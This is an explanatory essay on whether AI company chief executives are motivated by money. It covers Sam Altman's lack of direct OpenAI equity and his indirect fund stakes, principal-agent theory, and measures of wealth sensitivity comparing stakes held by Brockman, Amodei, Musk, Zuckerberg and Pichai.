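# Can a chief executive with no equity be motivated by money? Pay, ownership and incentives at AI companies

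## The question, and the argument behind it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, but he doesn't directly own any of its shares. Burleigh (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company* that most chief executives hold a stake that makes them richer when the company does well. OpenAI was then in talks to sell shares at a price that would value it at $500 billion. Altman's salary was $76,001. Some people conclude that he cannot be motivated by money, and that someone with nothing to gain from haste will be more careful with a dangerous technology. Others think the arrangement makes him harder to trust.

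Altman testified under oath on 16 May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on how to regulate AI. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness which rules they would write, and Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman said, to laughter. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money, and Altman replied, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." When Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, Altman answered, "I'm doing this because I love it."

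Listeners may conclude that the public can therefore trust him with safety, but he did not say that, and the conclusion goes well beyond his statement.

### How companies pay executives

Equity is ownership of part of a company, usually held as shares. If a company has a million shares, a person with 10,000 of them owns 1 percent of it, and those shares gain value when the company does. A salary is agreed in advance and stays the same that year whether the company doubles in value or halves.

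Two common forms of pay fall between salary and outright ownership. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. If an executive receives an option to buy at today's price of $10 and the price rises to $25, the option brings a gain of $15. If the price falls to $4, the executive leaves the option unused and loses nothing. A restricted stock unit is the promise of a share once some condition is met, such as the executive staying four years or the company listing on a stock market. At the same two prices it is worth $25 or $4, so its value falls as well as rises with the share price.

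Promised shares or options become the executive's property when they vest. Before then, an executive may own no equity but still stand to gain a large amount of money, depending on how the company performs.

A direct stake consists of shares, options and stock units held in the executive's own name or trusts. An indirect stake is any other holding whose value depends on the company, such as a share in a fund that owns part of it or in a firm that sells to it. This difference came up in court in May 2026, when Steven Molo, Elon Musk's lawyer in his lawsuit against OpenAI, challenged Altman for telling the senators he had no equity without mentioning an indirect interest (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

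### Why owners pay managers in shares

Owners of a large company cannot watch every choice its manager makes. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and the classic treatment is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. A retrospective, *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), puts the same idea at the centre of Jensen's work: people pursue their own objectives, and the resulting conflicts impose costs on organisations.

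Adam Smith raised this worry in 1776, long before the theory existed. He wrote that company directors manage "other people's money" and will not guard it as carefully as partners guard their own. Jensen and Meckling open their paper with the passage.

They added a way to reason about the size of the problem. A manager who owns the whole company loses a dollar for every dollar of its money spent on personal benefits, while one who owns 95 percent loses only 95 cents, because the other owners bear the remaining five. In general, a manager who owns a fraction α of the company and takes benefits that cost it F dollars loses α × F, and will keep taking them until the last dollar spent brings no more satisfaction than α dollars of the manager's own money.

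An invented example shows how a manager's ownership stake can affect a decision. A manager wants the company to spend $1 million on a project that will earn nothing but would give the manager $600,000 worth of pleasure. A manager who owned the whole company would turn it down, because they would bear the full $1 million cost. One who owned half the shares would bear only $500,000 of the cost and would go ahead, as would one with no shares, who would bear none of it.

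Jensen and Meckling's list of such benefits includes office furnishings, the respect of employees, charitable giving, buying supplies from friends, and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". But they thought it was probably a bigger problem that a manager with a smaller stake has less reason to put effort into finding new ventures or learning new technologies.

Owners can monitor the manager through audits, budgets and rules, and the manager can promise not to do certain things. Both cost money, and neither works perfectly. Jensen and Meckling call the value still lost the "residual loss", and they call the three costs together "agency costs". Owners can also pay the manager in shares, which raises α, the manager's ownership stake, so that the manager bears more of the damage and collects more of the gain.

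The basic model is deliberately simple. It holds the manager's wage constant, reduces everything to one decision, and at first leaves out monitoring. This isolates what ownership adds, but it doesn't show how a chief executive without shares will behave, because a real one can still lose the job or earn a better one.

### The no-equity argument

The favourable reading of Altman's position turns this reasoning around. If shares tie an executive to the company's financial success, an executive without them should be free of that tie. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

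1. The chief executive owns none of the company.
2. Someone who owns none of a company gains no money from its success.
3. Someone who gains no money from a company's success is not moved by money in running it.
4. Someone who is not moved by money in running a company will take more care over safety.

The argument succeeds if and only if all four hold, but even if it fails, the executive may be careful for other reasons.

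Premise 1 is a matter of fact about one person's holdings. Premise 2 is a general claim, and a doubtful one, because a company's success can also enrich its chief executive through indirect stakes or a future grant of shares. In September 2024 OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said that the board had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would benefit the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. Fortune (2024) carried the statement alongside reports of a possible 7 percent stake, worth perhaps $10 billion. Altman reportedly called the reports of that stake "ludicrous". Whatever Altman expected, an executive who thinks such a grant is likely has reason to care about the share price before owning any shares.

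Premise 3 is almost too obvious to question, provided that "gains no money" covers every way an executive could receive money. People tend to establish only that an executive has no shares, then treat the wider claim that the executive gains no money as proven. The premise also has a small gap, because people act on what they expect, and the hope of wealth can motivate someone even if the wealth never comes.

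The argument depends most on premise 4, which gets the least attention. It assumes that a company hurries because its chief executive wants personal wealth. But a company can need money badly even when its chief executive does not. Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's founders had concluded in 2017 that they must raise a great deal of money for computing, and that he did not believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. Any chief executive would face that pressure, regardless of personal wealth. *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) made the point early, noting that Altman's disavowal of a financial interest did not mean the company would stop pursuing revenue.

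Money is not the only private motive, either. Robison quoted Paul Graham, Altman's mentor and a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, on why Altman would work on something that would not make him richer. Graham gave two answers: many people do so once they have enough money, and "he likes power." Altman told an audience in June 2023 that he still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, and named impact, interesting conversations and an interesting life. Someone who badly wants to be at the centre of a great technological change may hurry as much as someone who wants to be paid for it. Graham's first answer is compatible with premise 4, but his second counts directly against it.

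### The investors' reply

Investors have tended to find the same facts worrying. According to Quartz, Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees at a staff meeting in September 2024 that investors were concerned about his lack of equity. Jensen and Meckling's arithmetic gives a reason for this concern. Owners lose money when a company wastes it or misses an opportunity, but an executive with no shares loses nothing. Such an executive has only their own interests to serve, and can spend the company's resources on fame, pet projects or ideals.

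Ideals belong on that list. Jensen and Meckling count charitable giving beyond the amount that pays for itself as a benefit to the manager, along with thick office carpets. Under the no-equity argument, a chief executive without shares would hold back a profitable product for safety's sake, even when the owners would not. That would cause the owners the same kind of loss.

Both camps believe that owning shares motivates an executive to raise the company's value. They disagree about whether this is good, which depends on how caution affects that value. If an accident would ruin the business, a large shareholder has a strong financial reason to prevent it. But if caution would mostly lose customers to a rival, or if the harm would fall on people outside the company, owning shares gives the executive a reason to move faster. The same firm can face both situations in different decisions.

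They also differ over whom the chief executive should serve. In an ordinary company, the shareholders are the principal. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation above its for-profit business, and Altman has said that the nonprofit will still govern after a stock market listing and that the mission will come before the share price. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reported that when asked what happens if the price drops, he answered, "Then it falls." If the foundation and its mission are the real principal, a large grant of shares could tie the chief executive's interests to those of the shareholders instead.

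Withholding equity, however, removes one of a chief executive's incentives to pursue profit without adding one to put safety first. This seems a more serious weakness in the no-equity argument than any forgotten stake held through a fund. Jensen and Meckling wrote that the agency problem arises in universities, co-operatives and government bodies as well as in firms with shareholders. A foundation that wants its chief executive to put safety first has the same problem, because it cannot see every choice the executive makes.

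### Gaining, wanting and deciding

Much of the dispute over Altman's pay confuses three questions: whether a person can gain money, whether the prospect motivates them, and whether it changes their decisions. Kennedy asked only about the money Altman received. Altman's reply about equity addressed what he could gain, and his remark about loving the work addressed what motivated him. The senators could not learn from either answer how he would choose between a safer release and an earlier one.

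Any combination of answers is possible. A billionaire may stand to gain another billion and hardly care. Someone else may care a great deal but choose as a disinterested person would, because the law, the board or a competitor leaves little choice. An executive with no stake and no desire for more money may still take large risks out of ambition or confidence in the product. Even if money does tempt an executive, it could do so in either direction, since an owner may want to ship quickly or to protect what they already have.

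Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Share registers, fund holdings and contracts help show what an executive can gain. Motive is harder to establish, because outsiders have mostly the executive's own word for it, and executives have an interest in how they appear. Altman's account has shifted in emphasis. In 2023 he spoke of having "enough money", while in 2026, when an interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true" and called his lack of equity a mistake. The useful evidence about the effect on decisions comes from comparing executives who differ in what they own but face similar choices. Holdings are the easiest of these to check, but the answer Kennedy got about them was still incomplete.

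## What Sam Altman owns of OpenAI, and why he took no shares

Altman holds no OpenAI shares, options or stock units in his own name, but he has an indirect stake because he put money into at least two investment funds that bought into the company. This weakens the argument that he has no equity and so cannot be motivated by money, though the sums were probably small next to his fortune. The possibility of a future grant weakens it more, because OpenAI's board has discussed giving him shares and nothing public rules it out.

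### A business inside a charity

Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit can pay salaries, but it must spend any surplus on its stated purpose. Nobody can own shares in one, so Altman could not have held equity in those years.

In 2017 the founders began negotiating over a for-profit arm that could sell shares to investors. They planned to own shares in it themselves, and they argued about how to divide the ownership. Altman told jurors in May 2026 that he had been frustrated because Musk's proposals did not reflect the other founders' time and effort, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He said he had wanted to stand up for two of them, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, later its chief scientist.

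The talks failed. According to Altman, Musk then stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, and Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable investors, far less than they needed. The Mendocino Voice reported from the trial that the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary after Musk left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI launched the subsidiary in 2019 as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could own a claim on its profits up to a limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure.

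In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its ownership in a recapitalization. Investors and employees exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares, which have no cap on their value. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft had about 27 percent, and employees and other investors had the rest.

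Altman had no direct claim to exchange in the recapitalization, and he came out of it with no direct equity. He still had none in May 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), though he owned large stakes in other companies that had done business with OpenAI.

### The reason he gave

Altman sat on the nonprofit's board, and his explanation for taking no shares was that a majority of its directors would then remain independent of the company, Robison reported in 2023. When OpenAI set up the for-profit arm in 2019, it adopted a rule that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Only directors without a stake in the decision, called disinterested directors, could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

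The makeup of the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 shows how the rule could bind. Its six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company. Brockman and Sutskever had equity. If Altman had owned some too, half the directors would have had a stake, and the board would have lost its disinterested majority.

The reason is credible, but Altman still had a choice. He could have taken shares and given up his board seat, or the nonprofit could have appointed another outsider. If he had taken shares, he would also have lost his vote on decisions where profit and the mission conflicted. Someone who cared about steering OpenAI might have minded that more than going without the money.

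This reason also weakened over time. Brockman and Sutskever lost their board seats in the upheaval of November 2023, and by September 2024 Altman was the only OpenAI employee among nine directors. Giving him a stake would not have affected the other eight. If the need for a disinterested majority had been the only obstacle, nothing would have stopped him from taking shares by the time investors were pressing him to do so.

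### A salary and two funds

Altman's salary in 2023 was $76,001, a tiny sum for the head of a large technology company. The figure comes from the 2023 tax filing of OpenAI's nonprofit, which became available in November 2024. It is public because American nonprofits must publish what they pay their top officers.

Altman has held his financial interest in OpenAI through funds. He used to run Y Combinator, and he is a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund that owns part of OpenAI. A limited partner puts money into a fund, leaves the investment decisions to its managers and collects a share of the proceeds. In 2023 Altman called his potential gain from this investment "immaterial".

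The size of Altman's indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator is not public. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, heard from someone who knows several OpenAI investors that Y Combinator owns about 0.6 percent of the company. At OpenAI's valuation at the time of $852 billion, that would be worth a little over $5 billion. If Altman's share of Y Combinator's holding were 1 percent, his stake would be worth about $51 million, and if it were 0.1 percent, about $5 million. Forbes estimated his net worth at $4 billion in 2026, so even the larger figure would be little more than 1 percent of his wealth.

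A holding like this can become important without its owner doing anything. OpenAI was valued at $27 billion in June 2023, and its valuation had risen more than thirtyfold by May 2026. A fund interest worth $1 million in June 2023 could have been worth up to $30 million by May 2026, less dilution from shares OpenAI issued to later investors. The end of the profit caps removed any limit on further gains.

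Altman disclosed the other fund in December 2024, in a podcast interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. He said he used to have some exposure to OpenAI through a fund run by Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, and had sold it because it was the easier of the two to sell. He didn't say when he sold it or for how much.

Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started, and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. OpenAI had no shares in its first years, so these were presumably not interests in the company.

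### Whether the Senate answer was accurate

When Altman told Senator Kennedy in May 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI," he had an interest in the Y Combinator fund and may still have had his interest in Sequoia's. Kennedy had asked only about money, and Altman brought up equity himself. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, which is rougher than the official record, Altman begins "I make no…" and then starts again with the remark about health insurance. He may have been about to say that he made no money and then decided against it.

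Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, testified alongside Altman. Seven months later Marcus wrote that Altman's answer was "only half the truth" and that he should have disclosed the indirect stake, which Marcus guessed might be worth tens of millions of dollars. That guess looks high for the date of the hearing. If Y Combinator's holding was around 0.6 percent then too, it was worth about $160 million at a $27 billion valuation, and Altman would have needed more than a twentieth of it to have even $10 million.

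Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, pressed Altman on this at the trial. According to the website AI Chief, Altman conceded that he had not mentioned the fund, but argued that people understand what it means to be a passive owner of many venture funds. Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor.

Altman's answer was accurate about his direct stake but incomplete about his financial interest, which was closer to what Kennedy wanted to know. His wording fits ordinary usage, since a saver whose pension fund holds Apple shares can honestly say they have no equity in Apple. But if Apple's chief executive had money in such a fund and gave a senator the same answer, listeners would reasonably expect to hear about the fund as well, because the chief executive's decisions affect its value.

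The omission doesn't look like an attempt to keep a secret. Robison reported the Y Combinator exposure five weeks after the hearing. According to the website Rude Vulture, a witness at the 2026 trial said that it had been on OpenAI's website "for as long as I can remember", though the witness could not recall when the board first learned of it. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about whether the founders had betrayed the charity, so the verdict doesn't settle how candid Altman had been with the Senate.

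### The 7 percent stake that did not come

In September 2024 OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and it was considering a new structure that would give its for-profit side more independence from the nonprofit. Bloomberg reported that the company was also considering giving Altman a 7 percent stake. At that valuation, the stake would have been worth $10.5 billion.

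The report appeared on a Wednesday, the day Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced she was leaving. On Thursday, Altman told a staff meeting that there was no plan to give him a "giant equity stake". *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) also quotes a more careful denial, "There are no current plans here." This is compatible with Taylor's statement, on the same day, that the board had discussed paying Altman in equity, because Altman denied only that there was a plan, and a board can discuss a grant long before it has a plan or a number.

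At the meeting, Altman and Friar also acknowledged the investors' worry about his lack of shares. Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024), in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*, found that a 7 percent stake was not unusual for the industry. A pay consultant, Jody Thelander, put the median holding at around 6.5 percent for male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million. Mark Zuckerberg had 28.2 percent of Facebook when it filed to go public. The investor Karthee Madasamy pointed out that it was strange for Altman to have had no stake to begin with.

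An unnamed source told Goldman and colleagues that investors were "pushing hard" and that Altman was resisting. According to the source, Altman said that people who did not understand "the intrinsic motivation of getting to helpful AGI faster" should not be investing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or surpass people at most work. The remark is second-hand, but if he said it, it gives some reason to doubt that a chief executive without shares will be more careful, because the motive he offered investors in place of profit was a wish to reach AGI sooner.

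Matt Levine, who writes the finance newsletter Money Stuff, found the episode very funny. He wrote that the place to reach in a career is where you offer to work for free and your bosses refuse to let you stay for less than $10 billion. He believed Altman that the pressure to take equity came from investors, who expect the founder of a hot start-up to own some of it. But he also called Altman the best in history at "business negging", or making people want something more by talking it down. In Levine's telling, Altman had helped OpenAI reach a $150 billion valuation by warning that its product might destroy humanity, and now he might receive $10 billion by calling the idea of such a stake ludicrous.

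Joking aside, turning down equity may really be a good way to be offered more of it. Altman's case has not supported this so far, since he still had no shares two years later.

### What the recapitalization and the listing papers settle

In 2024, a former OpenAI employee offered Goldman and colleagues a different guess, that Altman would let the new structure settle in and then leave the board and shareholders to decide what his future services were worth. Altman received no equity grant when the new structure took effect in October 2025, but he could still receive one later.

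Part of the cost of granting Altman shares would fall on the charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI had issued enough new shares at the recapitalization to give him 7 percent, every other holder's stake would have shrunk by 7 percent, and the Foundation's would have gone from 26 percent of the company to about 24.2 percent. At the $500 billion valuation of the time, that difference is worth roughly $9 billion. The Foundation's directors might still think the grant a good bargain, but only if they believed fairly strongly that shares would keep Altman in the job or make him better at it.

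The next natural occasion is a stock market listing. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, AP (2026) reported. American rules let a company submit a draft to the regulator in confidence, as long as it publishes the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The published version must set out what the top executives earn and own, including unvested awards. Until OpenAI publishes its filing, outsiders cannot know whether it provides for a grant to Altman. He has ruled out a listing in 2026, so publication may be a long way off.

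### What the hope of a later grant would do

The hope of a later grant gives Altman a stronger reason to care about OpenAI's value the likelier and larger the grant is. Suppose that Altman thinks there is a one in five chance that he will someday receive 7 percent of OpenAI. Each extra $100 billion of value would then add $1.4 billion to what he can expect:

0.2 × 0.07 × $100 billion = $1.4 billion

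The same $100 billion would add only about $6 million to his interest in the Y Combinator fund, if he owns 1 percent of the fund and it holds 0.6 percent of OpenAI. Even if he put the chance of a grant at one in a hundred, it would be worth $70 million to him, more than ten times the gain from the fund. A grant he may never get could therefore easily matter more to him than the fund, although the fund took up a good deal of the argument in court and in the press.

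The calculation assumes that the grant would be a fixed percentage of the company, but boards have other ways to pay. If OpenAI's board decided to give him shares worth $10 billion, a higher share price would mean that he received fewer of them. Stock options could even reverse the incentive for a while. An option usually fixes the purchase price on the day of the grant, so an executive who expects options has reason to want a low price on that day and a rise afterwards. A higher value before the grant helps such an executive only if it makes the board more generous.

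The prospect of an equity grant could influence Altman's decisions only if he thought a grant reasonably likely, expected it to be larger if OpenAI were worth more, and cared about the additional billions. He would also have to face choices in which caution lowers the company's value.

His replies mostly address the third of these conditions. He has said that he has enough money, and in 2024 he told some employees that there were "good reasons" for him not to take equity, without explaining them. His decision not to take it is better evidence than these statements. A 7 percent stake worth $10.5 billion in September 2024 would have been worth nearly $60 billion at the 2026 valuation, before allowing for new shares issued to others. Options on the same stake at the 2024 price would have gained about $49 billion. Someone set on getting rich from OpenAI had strong reason to accept equity in 2024,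 when investors were eager and the price was low. Holding out for a better offer would have been very expensive.

The phrase "no current plans" to give Altman equity covers only the present. He could remove the doubt by signing a contract that barred OpenAI from giving him equity while he runs it and for some years afterwards. He has announced no such commitment, and his most recent remarks suggest he is leaning towards taking equity.

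### "This big trust-destroying thing"

In an interview with Mark Guiducci of Vanity Fair on 11 September 2026, published on 5 October, Altman confirmed that he had no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He called taking no equity a mistake. He said most people do not think about the world that way, and that not having equity had "weirdly" become a "big trust-destroying thing". Vanity Fair disclosed on air that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI.

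Dina reported Altman as saying that money used to motivate him a great deal and that he still likes nice things, but there is no more "stuff" he wants. He gave this as the reason he wished he had just taken the stock. He seems to have meant that the shares would have changed little in his life, while going without them made people suspicious.

In June 2023 Altman joked that he had wondered about taking a single share so that he would never again have to answer the question of why he owned none. One share would not have changed his incentives. It would not have reassured investors, who wanted him to lose a great deal if OpenAI did badly, and the public would still not have known what else he stood to gain.

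Altman is probably right that going without equity made people trust him less, although the way he talked about it contributed. An executive with ordinary shares has an obvious financial motive, and people can allow for it. When Altman told the Senate he had no equity, he prompted people to look for some other financial motive, and each one they found, however small, made his statement look worse. If he had said in 2023 that he held no shares but had a little money in a fund that did, Molo would have had much less to use against him.

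Altman's public statement that he should have taken stock would also make it much easier for him to accept a grant worth billions of dollars, which would be embarrassing if he were still calling equity ludicrous. He may not have said it for that reason. Brockman did take equity, without investing any of his own money in OpenAI, and disclosed in court that it was worth nearly $30 billion, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026).

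## How much money rides on the company for the heads of AI firms

When OpenAI's value rises by 1 percent, Greg Brockman becomes about $300 million richer. Altman, his boss, gains perhaps $500,000 through the Y Combinator fund, and that assumes he owns as much as 1 percent of the fund. Wealth sensitivity is economists' term for how many dollars an executive gains or loses when the company's value changes by a given amount. It is a better guide to financial motive than salary is, but the three main ways of measuring it can rank the same executives differently.

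### Three measures of the same stake

*Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) studied more than 2,000 American chief executives from 1974 to 1986 and found that a chief executive gained $3.25 when the shareholders together gained $1,000. Shares the executives already owned accounted for $2.50, and pay, stock options and the threat of dismissal accounted for the other 75 cents. Jensen and Murphy thought the total far too low, since a chief executive who wasted $1 million of the shareholders' money would lose only $3,250.

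For someone whose only link to the company is shares, this measure is the fraction owned, α, in another form:

gain per $1,000 of shareholder wealth = $1,000 × α

Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman (1998) answered in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* that a tiny fraction of a huge company can still be a fortune. They looked at what an executive gains when the company's value changes by a given percentage, and found that ordinary changes in value often moved chief executives' wealth by millions of dollars. If the company is worth V dollars, then:

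gain per 1 percent rise = 0.01 × α × V

Alex Edmans, Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2009) divided this kind of figure by the executive's annual pay in *A Multiplicative Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium*, because a gain of $100,000 means more to someone who earns $200,000 a year than to someone who earns $20 million. They also wanted a measure that didn't vary with company size. Heads of large companies tend to own smaller percentages, which lowers Jensen and Murphy's figure, but those stakes tend to be worth more dollars, which raises Hall and Liebman's.

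Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned about 0.02 percent of it in mid-2025, a stake worth roughly $440 million, and his pay for 2024 was $10.7 million. The hypothetical head of a machinery maker worth $50 million owns 20 percent of it and earns $100,000 a year. When a company's shareholders gain $1,000 in total, the machinery boss gets $200 and Pichai gets 20 cents. But when each company's value rises by 1 percent, Pichai gains more, $4.4 million compared with $100,000. Relative to pay, the machinery boss's gain is again larger, because it equals a full year's pay, while Pichai's equals about five months' worth.

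Each measure suits a different kind of decision. A $10 million corporate jet that the company doesn't need costs the same at a small company as at a large one, so the relevant measure is the fraction of the company that the chief executive owns. The release date of an AI model can change the value of the whole company, so the chief executive's gain from a 1 percent rise in that value is the most useful measure for judging whether money might hurry a release. Dividing that gain by pay is a sensible way to allow for how much the money means to a person, but it doesn't work for executives who take a token salary, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who is paid a salary of $1 at Meta.

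### Six stakes compared

The table shows direct stakes. Musk's row shows his stake in SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026. The values for Musk, Zuckerberg and Pichai are rounded estimates as of the dates shown, and share prices have changed since.

| Executive | Direct stake | Annual pay | Gain per 1 percent rise in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | None | $76,001 salary (2023) | Nothing directly, perhaps $0.5 million through a fund |
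| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | About 3.5 percent, nearly $30 billion (May 2026) | Not public | About $300 million |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | About 237 million shares, $20 billion (November 2026) | $18 million in 2025, salary now $1.4 million | About $200 million |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Roughly two-fifths, $500 billion (February 2026) | Mostly share grants that depend on milestones | About $5 billion |
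| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13 percent, over $200 billion (2025) | $27 million in 2024, nearly all for security | Over $2 billion |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | About 0.02 percent, $440 million (mid-2025) | $10.7 million in 2024 | About $4.4 million |

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is missing because Alphabet publishes neither his pay nor his shareholding. American companies must disclose these for the chief executive, the finance chief and the next three best-paid executive officers, and Alphabet does not count Hassabis among its executive officers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he has unvested stock units or whether any bonus depends on how DeepMind's models perform. He may have less money riding on his company than Amodei, or far more than Pichai. He attracts much less suspicion about money than Altman does, although the public knows less about his finances.

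Brockman said in court that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, but Forbes estimated his fortune at $25.5 billion in September 2026, according to The Business Index's *Greg Brockman Is Now Worth Eight Times More Than Sam Altman* (2026). Even on the lower figure, he would gain around $250 million if the company's value rose by 1 percent.

Amodei's row can be worked out from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic didn't give a total share count, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found a way to estimate one. The company had put 846.8 million shares into a new fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and described them as 5 percent of all its shares, counting those it might still have to issue. That makes about 16.9 billion shares. Amodei's 240.6 million come to 1.4 percent. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) raised money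 at a valuation of $965 billion, so his stake and his gain per 1 percent were:

0.014 × $965 billion = $13.5 billion

0.01 × $13.5 billion = $135 million

His salary is $1.4 million. A 1 percent rise in Anthropic's value was therefore worth 96 years of it.

Anthropic has since gone public, and the sums are now larger. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83 each and that they closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading. By the following afternoon the price had dropped to about $85, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that price, Amodei's remaining 237 million shares were worth about $20 billion. The fall of roughly $12 a share had reduced their value by $2.9 billion in a day, about two thousand times his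 annual salary.

Rankings of executive pay leave out nearly all of the money a chief executive has riding on the company. *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, placed Amodei in the middle of a ranking of technology chief executives by pay, above the heads of Alphabet and Amazon and below those of Oracle and Nvidia. His annual pay was less than twice that of Alphabet's Sundar Pichai, but he gains about 45 times as much as Pichai from a 1 percent rise in the value of their respective companies.

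If releasing a model three months early added 5 percent to a company's value, Amodei would gain about $1 billion, Brockman $1.5 billion and Altman about $2.5 million. If the early release led to an accident that halved the company's value, Amodei would lose $10 billion and Altman about $25 million. Altman therefore has a much weaker financial incentive to rush, as his defenders believe, but also a much weaker one to avoid an accident.

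### Anthropic's seven equal founders

Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Before the listing, they each held almost the same number of shares, from about 232 million to 244 million. Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, held the most, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, ranked sixth. Benjamin Mann has also been there from the start and is often called a co-founder, but Anthropic doesn't count him as one in its filing, and his stake is not public.

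Anthropic deliberately pays its founders equally, under a philosophy of internal pay parity, according to Gerut (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Pay consultant Robin Ferracone called the arrangement very unusual because founders' pay generally diverges as their jobs do, according to a Chinese summary of Gerut's article by 张, *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权，IPO后持股价值或高达2000亿美元*.

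The founders also sold equal numbers of shares. Anthropic's (2026) pricing announcement listed 23,648,646 shares for sale by existing holders. That is exactly 3,378,378 for each of the seven founders, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that each sold about 3.38 million, so the founders appear to have been the only sellers. Each received about $280 million before costs for 1.4 percent of their holding.

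Anthropic had to disclose pay only for Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, because it names only those two as executive officers. *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026) reports that he received $17,958,298 in 2025. That included a salary of $654,167, stock and options worth $13.3 million, and $4 million in "other compensation". Of that $4 million, $2.7 million went on bodyguards and other security, which is hardly income in the usual sense. Daniela Amodei had the same salary and received $16.4 million in total. Anthropic doubled both salaries to $1.4 million in July 2026.

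The board also gave each sibling about 1.4 million stock options and 2.4 million restricted stock units in February 2026, and 537,000 more units in July, according to 张. The units vest quarterly after the listing, provided the two stay at the company. At $85 a share, each sibling's units are worth about $250 million.

The listing condition gave both of them a new reason to take the company public, but $250 million was a small addition for people who already held $13.5 billion of the company. The new units increased the number of shares they had at stake in Anthropic by a little over 1 percent. Listing also allows the founders to start selling their other shares, some about six months after the first day of trading and the rest after about a year, and that is worth far more to them than the units.

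The two directors who will oversee executive pay also have money in Anthropic. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the pay committee. A few weeks after he joined the board, he bought about $10 million of Anthropic stock through a company he owns with his wife. Yasmin Razavi, the other member, is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds have put $777 million into Anthropic since 2023. Investors usually want the people who set pay to own shares, for the reasons Jensen and Meckling gave. But both members have a financial interest in whether the founders are paid for caution that would lower the share price.

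Equal stakes probably spare Anthropic some quarrels like those Altman described among OpenAI's founders in 2017. But each founder also gains or loses about $200 million when the company's value changes by 1 percent. If money biases the founders' judgement about a release, it will tend to bias all seven in the same direction, and none of them can give the others the view of someone with no money at stake. At OpenAI, the chief executive might in principle give his president that view.

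The staff's wealth also depends heavily on the share price. Cameron reported that Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion stock options at an average purchase price of $2.91, along with over 1.1 billion other units of equity. A 1 percent rise in the share price from $85 would make those holdings about $2.5 billion more valuable, more than twelve times Amodei's own gain. Even a chief executive with no shares who wanted to delay a product would have to persuade colleagues whose savings depended on it.

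### Does a billionaire have enough money?

Altman has said that he has enough money, and to many people this is the most natural reason to think that money no longer motivates him. A person with $3 billion invested at 3 percent above inflation could spend $90 million a year forever, so it's hard to see what another billion would add.

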